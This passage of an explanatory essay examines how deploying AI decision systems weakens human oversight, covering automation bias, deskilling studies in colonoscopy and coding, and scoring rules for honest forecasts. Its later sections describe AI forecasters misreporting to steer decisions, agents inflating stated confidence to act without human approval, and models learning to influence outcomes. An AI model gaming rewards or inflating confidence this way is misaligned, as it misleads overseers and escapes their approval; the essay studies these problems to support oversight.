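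Suppose 100 patients are developing sepsis. Doctors worry about 70 of them and order a lactate test, and the model flags 63 of those 70. It flags only 6 of the 30 patients without an order, so its sensitivity in a silent test is 69 percent. The hospital then tells staff to order lactate tests only after an alert. If the model now flags all patients at the rate it flagged those without an order, its sensitivity falls to 20 percent. The real fall would probably be smaller, because patients who worry their doctors also tend to have worse vital signs, which the model could still use.

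Under this rule, the model's calculations stay the same but its inputs change. Perdomo's proof that a forecaster can always stay calibrated does not cover this case, because it assumes that forecasts do not affect the inputs. The loss would also be greatest in places with few resources or little experience of recognising a condition, where an early warning would be most valuable. Yang and colleagues note that key inputs may be missing in such places.

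The danger is smaller if the model has less authority. Doctors who treat the alert as one more opinion still order tests when they are worried, so the model continues to receive the kind of information it learned from. A model that relies mainly on routine measurements taken from every patient would also lose less information, even if staff waited for its alerts.

The hospital might not notice the decline, because the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used also depends on what staff do, and the model appears more sensitive when staff find fewer of the patients it misses. Suppose that 40 of the 80 patients the model misses eventually become so ill that someone orders cultures and antibiotics, while the other 40 recover or die without them. The records then show 60 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 20, so its sensitivity appears to be 33 percent when it is really 20 percent.

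## Do people lose the skill to check the system?

In the sepsis example, doctors stopped ordering tests because the hospital told them to wait for an alert. They still knew how to recognise sepsis, so the hospital could undo much of the damage by withdrawing the instruction. After several years of waiting for alerts, experienced doctors might have become slower to recognise sepsis, and doctors who trained there after the change might never have learned how. The hospital would then have lost part of its reason for giving the system authority, which was that staff could notice the system's errors.

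*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where operators were moving from running a process by hand to watching a computer run it. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator responsible for the rest, mainly abnormal conditions. These are harder to handle than ordinary conditions, so the operator needs more skill than before but gets less practice. Suppose a nurse used to assess 1,000 patients a year, 50 of whom were hard to judge. If software now handles the 950 ordinary patients and refers the other 50 to the nurse, the nurse gets a twentieth of the practice and sees only hard cases.

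Bainbridge also noticed that the people monitoring early automated plants had learned to run the process by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. An early test of human oversight can therefore be too favourable, because it measures how well people who trained without the system can check it. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the largest investment in training, because they fail so rarely that operators hardly ever practise taking over.

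### Inattention, lost skill and skill never learned

A doctor can miss a system's error without having lost any skill. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, and it may disappear as soon as the system is off. Deskilling, which lasts longer, means that people do worse without the system than they did before they had it. Newcomers who have always worked with the system have no earlier performance to measure against, so an organisation would have to compare them with people who trained without it to find out what they failed to learn.

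Ordinary records rarely separate these effects. The 2026 paper *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* distinguishes skills people already have from skills they are still forming. Data on how people use AI at work come mostly from skilled workers and measure what people produce rather than what they learn. A trainee and an expert who both use a good system may produce equally good work.

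The largest measured effects come from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Radiologists don't lose a skill in one session, so they were following advice that many of them could have corrected. But real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one, so the experiment doesn't measure how often radiologists are misled in practice.

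People also overlook what a system fails to flag. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The typical reader found 71 percent of the cancers that the AI missed when working alone, but 39 percent when shown the AI's prompts.

Suppose that software with this effect misses 20 of every 100 cancers. At their unaided rate, readers would catch 14 of those 20 and miss 6. At the lower rate, they would catch 8 and miss 12. A hospital that tested the software and the readers separately, then combined the results, would expect 6 missed cancers per 100 but get 12. The experiment was small and used cases chosen to contain many AI errors, so the true gap may be smaller.

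The readers in both experiments were free to ignore the AI, so even optional advice can weaken the human check that makes it seem safe to give a system more authority. Warning people about the problem may not prevent it. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. The weakness also extends to human advice, since wrong advice in another experiment did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert.

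### Two studies of colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure.

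Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then ran only on some days, so the same doctors still did some procedures without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The researchers compared unaided procedures from the three months before and the three months after the software arrived.

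Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table compares procedures done without AI in the two countries. An odds ratio below 1 means doctors were less likely to find something after using AI than before.

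| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the "after" procedures | While doctors used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
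| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The fall in detection at the Polish centres is too large to be due to chance alone, but AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that the extra work, rather than the software, might have lowered detection. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.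 Without those times, we cannot tell whether the doctors were hurrying.

The patients may also have been different. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the odds ratio, but the waiting-list patients could have had fewer adenomas for reasons not in the records. By a rough calculation, if the 587 extra patients explained the entire fall, doctors would have found adenomas in only about 14 percent of them, half the earlier rate. Patients under 60 in this study had about that rate, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. A change in patients might explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

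The fall was also uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors did about a quarter of the procedures, and their detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be chance. A group with an unusually high rate in one period tends to be closer to average in the next, even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the two centres that started with the highest rates.

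Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. They were still practising, with at least 648 unaided procedures in the second period, and Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when the software was on. If the Polish doctors carried that habit into their unaided procedures, the result would be closer to lingering automation bias than to a loss of ability.

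In a later letter to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that some of what looks like deskilling is "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do next. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who wait for the software's markings may stop searching systematically and miss lesions it doesn't recognise. The study did not record where doctors directed their attention, so it can't settle this disagreement. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

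The Norwegian results don't rule out some loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23 percent, which would be a fall, to about 31 percent, which would be a rise. An odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both countries' results for experienced doctors, and on a rough calculation the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance (p is about 0.07). Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the final stage. The inexperienced group's final-stage procedures also came an average of 17 months after their first-stage ones, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

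In Poland, doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before and after the software was introduced (0.062 and 0.063 per procedure). The fall in detection there may therefore have been mainly in small growths. The Norwegian study would not have counted these, because its measure of detection leaves out growths smaller than 5 millimetres.

Timing may matter more than any of this, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to become dependent on it.

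The two studies fit a simple explanation, that doctors search less carefully while they are used to working with the software and recover after they stop. Neither supports the claim that AI permanently damages experienced doctors' skills. Sánchez calls the evidence for deskilling only a "signal", in a review that includes the Polish study but not the Norwegian one. The software in both studies had very little authority, because it only marked the screen and the doctor still did the whole examination.

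Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the randomized trials that persuade hospitals to adopt such software may have overstated its benefit by comparing it with unaided doctors whose performance had declined after using AI. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures before the software arrived. Afterward, they found them in 25.3 percent of procedures with it and 22.4 percent without it. Detection with the software was 2.9 points higher than without it but 3.1 points lower than before it arrived, though the second difference could be chance. Zhou replies that the suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the doctors doing the unaided procedures in each trial had already been using AI. If they had, a decline in human performance could have counted as evidence for giving the software more authority.

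### What accountants forgot and pilots kept

People may lose more skill when a system does the whole task for years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the tool, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers one case and has no comparison group, but the accountants, unlike the Polish doctors, had gone years without practising the tasks the software performed.

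In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that workers and managers can both fail to notice such a decline. The accounts are correct as long as the software works, so nobody has much reason to ask whether the staff could produce them unaided. An organisation could therefore keep citing its experts as a safeguard after they had lost the relevant expertise.

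Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to have more of these problems.

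The second group of skills matters more for someone who has to check a system. A pilot who can land by hand but doesn't notice a failed instrument may not take over in time. The evidence on manual skills is mixed, since Budzyń and colleagues cite other aviation research in which heavy use of automation reduced them.

### Learning with an assistant

The accountants and pilots had learned their jobs before they came to depend on automation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were still learning. In a randomized trial at the AI company Anthropic, they asked 52 software engineers to complete two short programming tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of the engineers had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

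The engineers with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and those without it scored 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, although all 26 who had it finished both tasks and 4 of the 26 without it did not.

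They also watched recordings of the engineers at work and sorted those with the assistant by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
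| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The engineers who used the assistant to do their checking learned least and took longest. But the groups were tiny, and only access to the assistant was randomized. The engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners.

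The trial measured what people remembered immediately after a session of about an hour, not what they could do after months of work. More than half of the participants reported at least seven years of coding experience, although a summary by Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". The average score was lower with the assistant at every level of experience, so experience in general did not seem to protect them. An expert who moves to an unfamiliar tool has to learn again, so an organisation with experienced staff could have the same problem whenever it replaces its tools or takes on a new kind of case.

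The assistant in that trial answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expected a greater loss with coding agents, which edit the code directly and require less thought from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students each build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used a coding agent, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent produced more accurate websites in less time, but they did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked.

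Balepur and colleagues then asked everyone to add features without the agent. The students who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started from better websites. But among students whose first websites were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. With the agent, students with weak backgrounds had submitted websites as accurate as those of stronger students but understood them less well, so a supervisor who saw only the websites could not have told who could check the agent's work.

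Not every experiment has found that AI reduces understanding. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered four questions about each piece of code they read, averaging 3.22 correct with AI help and 3.23 without it. These scores were close to the maximum, so a modest difference would have been hard to detect. The task was also to understand the code, whereas in the two other experiments people could finish the task without understanding it.

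Evidence from outside the laboratory is still indirect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practise in a style consistent with AI assistance, and that AI adoption by established users did not explain the difference between cohorts. But it does not claim to show that AI caused the change.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some lost skills are no cause for regret. Rinta-Kahila mentions that satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, but most of them manage well enough with a phone. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that when younger surgeons began to train in laparoscopic surgery, which uses small incisions and a camera, the surgeon Nabil Chehade worried that they would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. By his account, the technology had advanced so far fifteen or twenty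 years later that surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

If AI follows the same course, efforts to preserve the old skills could waste money and even harm patients. A hospital that maintains doctors' skills by making them work without a helpful system gives some patients worse care today to guard against a failure that may never happen.

However, the laparoscopy example depends on two conditions. The new technique became able to deal with its own complications, and surgeons could see whether it had, because a patient with an untreated complication gets visibly worse. Until the technique could do this, patients needed surgeons who could still open the abdomen. Chehade says that people "need to work towards" solutions, and does not suggest that the problem solved itself.

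An advisory system meets the same conditions if there is good evidence of its errors that does not depend on people checking its output. Sánchez describes an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease that met its targets in a trial of 900 people without a specialist reviewing the images at the point of care. Breast screening also provides evidence later, because many missed cancers cause symptoms before the next appointment. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, 1.55 per 1,000 had such a cancer after AI-supported screening and 1.76 per 1,000 after standard screening. If a programme keeps collecting results like these, it can learn that its system is failing even if its staff have become worse at reading mammograms.

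A court that jails every high-scoring defendant lacks that kind of evidence, and a hospital that treats every high-scoring patient will find it hard to interpret. In those places, human judgement may be the main remaining way to find errors. The skill to check the system matters as long as the organisation relies on human checking to justify the system's authority. If the organisation lets the skill lapse, it should stop counting human oversight as a safeguard and ask whether the remaining evidence is enough to justify that authority.

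### Does checking take the same skill as doing?

Some checks take much less skill than the task itself. When colonoscopy software marks a spot, the doctor only has to look at it to see whether it is a growth. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, and that this may be why AI has helped doctors find cancers and adenomas but not, so far, solve difficult diagnostic problems. In a trial of 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. If the doctors had been able to recognise its correct answers, they could have scored close to 92 percent. The trial didn't test whether difficulty checking the answers held them back, and they may instead have asked GPT-4 poor questions.

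The skill needed to check the software also depends on the kind of error. A false alarm shows the doctor where to look, but the doctor can find a growth the software missed only by searching the rest of the bowel without its help. A doctor who has lost the habit of searching could therefore stay good at rejecting false alarms while becoming much worse at finding missed growths. A hospital that assessed its doctors by how often they correctly overrode the software's alerts would not detect this decline.

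Even when checking work is easier than doing it, people may need to do the work to learn how to check it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz so that syntax errors, which an AI query or a web search can easily correct, would affect the scores less. They tested whether people could read code, find its errors and understand the ideas behind it, all of which an engineer needs when supervising an AI. Engineers who had worked without the AI assistant scored higher. But those who had asked it only conceptual questions scored about as well as the average engineer without it, so learning to check may depend more on working through the problem than on writing every line.

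It may also be possible to teach checking directly. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI-generated code containing deliberate errors and reported that they practised reading, tracing and repairing it. About 64 percent agreed that they understood their own code better than code from an AI. These self-reports don't establish that the students became better at finding errors.

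Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, no training will let the person repeat its reasoning in time. The person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, but can still do that well by knowing something the computer does not. For example, a nurse who knows what a deteriorating patient looks like can notice that a low-scoring patient looks grey, without calculating the risk better than the software. Nurses can keep that skill while using an automated score if they still examine all their patients. If the hospital lets the score decide whom they examine, they will see fewer low-scoring patients, whose deterioration the software is most likely to miss.

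## Does a system still have reason to report honestly when its reports decide?

As staff get worse at checking a system, the organisation depends more on the system's reports being honest. Here, a report is honest if it matches the best estimate of the forecaster, whether a person or an AI system. An organisation can pay people according to how their forecasts turn out, and developers can train an AI system on a numerical reward. In both cases, a formula determines which report earns the most. This matters even if an AI system intends nothing, because training reinforces whatever reports the formula rewards.

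### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast r and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If the forecaster believes the event has probability p, the expected loss has the same two parts as the squared error discussed earlier:

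p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when r = p. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects a loss of 0.21 from saying 70 percent and 0.25 from saying 90 percent. Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers already use a version of it to train large language models.

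All this assumes that the forecaster's report doesn't affect p. The hospital's silent test met that condition because nobody acted on the scores. Once people act on a forecast, the forecaster can affect p as well as r.

### When the forecast picks the option

Suppose a hospital can give a group of patients treatment A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or treatment B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. Only the forecaster knows these figures. The hospital asks for a forecast of each treatment's chance of success, gives the treatment with the higher forecast, and applies the Brier score to that forecast.

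If the forecaster reports honestly, the hospital chooses A and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the hospital chooses B and the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The forecast for B is correct, and the hospital never tests the false forecast for A because nobody receives A. Lying therefore gives the forecaster a better record than honesty would, while successes fall from 60 to 10 per 100 patients.

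The false report scores better because the Brier score rewards predictability, and a treatment that nearly always fails is easy to predict. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike) gives a single expert the right incentives when the organisation always picks the option with the highest forecast. They also found asymmetric rules that do. A simple one gives the forecaster a bonus of 1 for each success and subtracts the Brier loss. If the chosen treatment succeeds with probability p, an honest forecaster expects p − p(1 − p) = p². That is 0.36 if the hospital chooses A and 0.01 if it chooses B, so the forecaster does best by getting A chosen and reporting its chance correctly.

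This bonus still gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate about the rejected treatment. The forecaster could report anything below 0.6 for B and earn the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that whenever an expert's reports determine the decision, an organisation can elicit only the expected value of the recommended option. That may be enough for today's choice, but the hospital would know little about B if A later became unavailable.

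The bonus for success also stops working when several forecasters compete. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, people take turns revising the forecast for each option, and the organisation acts on the final forecasts. The organisation pays each person for improving on the previous forecast, so that it doesn't pay twice for the same information. Suppose the market's forecast is 80 percent for option A and 50 percent for option B. A trader agrees about A but believes that B has a 70 percent chance. If the trader honestly raises B to 70, the organisation still chooses A, never learns how B would have done, and pays the trader nothing. If the trader raises B to 81, the organisation chooses B, and the trader expects to profit by reducing the Brier loss by 0.2² − 0.11² = 0.028. By the trader's own estimate, the organisation has swapped an 80 percent chance of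 success for a 70 percent one. The bonus doesn't prevent this, because the organisation pays the trader the difference between the old score and the new one, and the bonus is in both scores and cancels out.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule solves this problem in a decision market that always picks the option with the highest forecast. The trader in the example exaggerates even though they are forecasting in their own subject and the payment formula is strictly proper for each option taken separately.

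### Giving every option a chance

Yiling Chen and colleagues found that honesty becomes optimal again if the organisation sometimes chooses each option at random and adjusts the scores to match. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, set out the calculation. Let φ be the probability that the organisation chooses a given option. If it does choose that option, it divides the forecaster's score by φ. The option's expected contribution to the total is then

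φ × (1/φ) × (expected score) = expected score,

so φ disappears. The forecaster expects the same total as if the organisation had tried every option and scored every forecast, and can no longer gain by changing which option it picks.

The hospital might give the treatment with the higher forecast 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time. The table shows the forecaster's expected loss under three arrangements.

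| Arrangement | Honest report (A 0.6, B 0.1) | False report (A 0.05, B 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the treatment with the higher forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Give it 95% of the time, without adjusting scores | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Give it 95% of the time and divide each score by its probability | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Randomizing alone hardly helps, because the hospital rarely tests the false forecast for A. Dividing by the probability makes each of those tests count 20 times as much.

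Randomising gives 5 percent of patients a treatment that everyone expects to be worse, so even with honest forecasts, 57.5 patients in 100 recover instead of 60. Cutting the random share to 1 percent raises this to 59.5, but it also raises the multiplier to 100. An honest forecaster who gave B a 10 percent chance would then lose 81 points if the hospital randomly chose B and it worked, whereas an ordinary Brier loss never exceeds 1. Wang and Pfeiffer designed a version in which traders buy securities and can lose only what they paid for them. The organisation then bears the risk instead, and it cannot know its largest possible loss in advance.

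Forecasters don't need to know the probabilities for this to work, but they must believe that the organisation would carry out an option that looks bad. If a hospital promised to randomise and then overruled every draw it disliked, the first row of the table would apply again. Always choosing the option with the highest forecast therefore conflicts with this method of keeping forecasts honest, even if only a small share of decisions would be random.

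### Scoring against something other than the outcome

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) avoid randomizing by asking forecasters to predict a proxy, which is other evidence about the options that the organisation will see whatever it decides. For the hospital, the proxy might be an independent doctor's opinion of each treatment. Suppose the doctor favours a treatment two-thirds of the time when it would work and one-third of the time when it would not. A forecaster who gives A a 60 percent chance of success should predict a favourable opinion with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, or 53 percent. For B, the figure is 37 percent. The hospital scores both predictions immediately, converts them back into chances of success, and gives every patient treatment A.

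If the organisation has no evidence of its own, it can pay one adviser a share of its profits and use that adviser's information as the proxy. It can also ask two people separately and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the basic version in a simulation with two options and three software agents, each with a little information. After about five million rounds of learning, the organisation chose as well as a statistical model given all the agents' information.

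The proxy has to come from someone who has separate information and is not colluding with the forecasters. A doctor who read the AI system's forecast before giving an opinion would not qualify, because the system would partly be predicting its own influence. A doctor who has lost the skill to judge treatments would also be of little use. If such a doctor's opinions were favourable for 55 percent of treatments that work and 45 percent of those that do not, the two predictions would be 51 and 46 percent. Honesty would still earn the best expected score, but the forecaster would lose very little by misreporting. Deskilling can therefore weaken both this safeguard and the direct check on the system's output.

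### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the examples so far, the forecast determined which treatment the hospital gave but not how well that treatment worked. When nurses watch high-scoring patients more closely, the forecast also changes the outcome it describes. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. The monitored patients in the earlier example deteriorated at a rate of 60 percent minus half the forecast, so the honest forecast was 40 percent.

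They proved that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only honest forecast does not earn the best score, even when people react only mildly to the forecast. Under fairly weak assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

For the Brier score and a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the outcome's resulting probability is at most the strength of people's reaction multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50 percent. For the monitored patients, the gap equals this limit. The best-scoring forecast is nearly 4 percentage points too high with a reaction coefficient of 0.5, and 24 points too high with a coefficient of 1.5. Giving the forecast more authority therefore increases how much the system must misreport to get the best score.

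For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a better scoring rule could, in principle, fix this. If the organisation knows a limit on how strongly people react to the forecast, it can design a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as it likes. But every such rule has extremely uneven stakes. It might have to offer an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the true chance is near two-thirds, and a few cents when it is near one-half. The imbalance grows exponentially as the organisation demands more accuracy. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only in the range where the stakes are high.

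When people react to forecasts and there are three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest. If the reactions are weak, the tightest limit on error that any rule can guarantee is roughly proportional to their strength. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the Brier score with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions. The best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, which is like moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. They assumed that outcomes respond linearly to forecasts, so the result shows that sizeable errors are possible but not how common they are in practice.

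Even an honest forecast can do harm if several different forecasts would each come true once published. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the prediction, a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would be correct once published. The scoring rules that keep forecasts nearly honest for yes-or-no outcomes still favour either the lowest or the highest of these. A system trained on a rule that favours the highest would learn to publish 90 percent, making a run likely, when a forecast of 10 percent would also have been correct and would probably have prevented the run.

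An organisation could also try to catch misreports. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studied a forecaster who faces audits, with a larger expected penalty for a larger misreport. In one model, the true probability moves part of the way toward the forecast. Suppose it starts at 70 percent and moves a quarter of the way. Without audits, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 80 percent. If the expected penalty equals the square of the misreport, the best forecast drops to 73.3 percent, and if the penalty is ten times as large, to 70.5 percent. Raising the penalty further never brings it all the way to 70, because as the exaggeration gets smaller, the penalty shrinks faster than the gain.

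Chan found that honesty becomes optimal if the organisation pays a flat fee and relies on the audit alone. But the auditor must then have some idea of the true probability, which is what the organisation was paying the forecaster to estimate. Chan also doubts there is a clear way to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

A newer proposal makes two AI forecasters compete by rewarding each only for the difference between its score and the other's. An outcome that is easier to predict then helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. In small experiments, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) found that models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes, even where doing so would have improved their forecasts. Competition also eliminated this behavior in models that had already learned it, and did so faster than removing the reward for it.

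### When permission to act is part of the reward

A forecaster can also have a direct interest in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from a park to a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the mayor moves indoors at 50 percent and the forecaster believes the chance is 40 percent, saying 50 adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier loss. The forecaster will exaggerate if the booking is worth more than that. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score plus compensation for any loss from the decision. This makes honesty optimal if the mayor knows how much the booking is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor has only a rough idea, the payment limits the misreport but doesn't rule it out.

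Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study the same conflict in AI systems that may act alone when they report enough confidence. A coding agent, for example, might report 92 percent confidence in a change to a program and then make the change without waiting for a person to approve it. Suppose developers reward the system both for accurate confidence reports and for the tasks it completes without approval. If p is the system's true chance of success, r is the confidence it reports and t is the threshold, its expected reward is, up to a constant,

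−w_C(r − p)² + w_A if r ≥ t, and −w_C(r − p)² otherwise.

Here w_C is the weight on calibration and w_A is the reward for acting alone. If the system's true confidence is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.8, an honest report incurs no penalty but doesn't allow the system to act alone. Reporting 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.01w_C and gains w_A, so the system scores higher by inflating its report whenever w_A exceeds 0.01w_C. At a true confidence of 0.5, the penalty for reporting 0.8 would be nine times as large, so this reward mainly distorts reports on tasks where the system's confidence is just below the threshold.

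The organisation could raise the threshold. If w_A is 0.01w_C and the organisation wants to approve tasks with a true chance of at least 0.8, it can require a reported confidence of at least 0.9. Inflating a report to 0.9 is worthwhile only for tasks at 0.8 or above, so the organisation approves the right ones. But it has to know the ratio of the two weights, and every task with a true chance between 0.8 and 0.9 is reported as exactly 0.9. If w_A is more than 0.04w_C, even a threshold of 1 lets through some tasks below 0.8.

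Lovén and colleagues call the conflict a trilemma because a system can have any two of these properties but not all three: choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence accurately, and always acting without approval. A system that is honest and always acts alone must sometimes choose a safer, less useful action. The proof requires only that the system's true chance of success is below the threshold for some of the most useful actions.

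It also requires accurate confidence on each task, which is stricter than the usual definition of calibration. Suppose a system has a 95 percent chance of success on half its tasks and 70 percent on the other half. If it reports 82.5 percent on every task, it is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, and every task clears an 80 percent threshold. An auditor who compared its stated confidence with its overall success rate would find nothing wrong, although half the tasks should have gone to a person. If the system inflates its confidence by 10 points on a set of similar tasks, the audit can catch it. But by Lovén and colleagues' formula, the audit may need about 600 recorded outcomes to keep the chance of a false alarm or a missed inflation below 5 percent.

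### The experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, using 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks with known answers. They generated up to 32 answers to each task and calculated the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned to the words. A program then selected the answer with the highest combined reward for calibration and for clearing the threshold. They tested 540 configurations, combining six settings for the number of answers, six weights on acting alone, three thresholds and five random seeds.

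When there was no reward for acting alone, selecting from 32 answers per task halved the Brier loss compared with taking a single answer. Raising that reward from zero to four times the calibration weight increased the loss by 41 percent, an average difference of 1.10 standard deviations (Cohen's d). When the threshold was 0.7, 66 percent of the selected answers to tasks below it had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 percent without selection. The main comparison also held for two other small models (d = 0.76 and 1.06).

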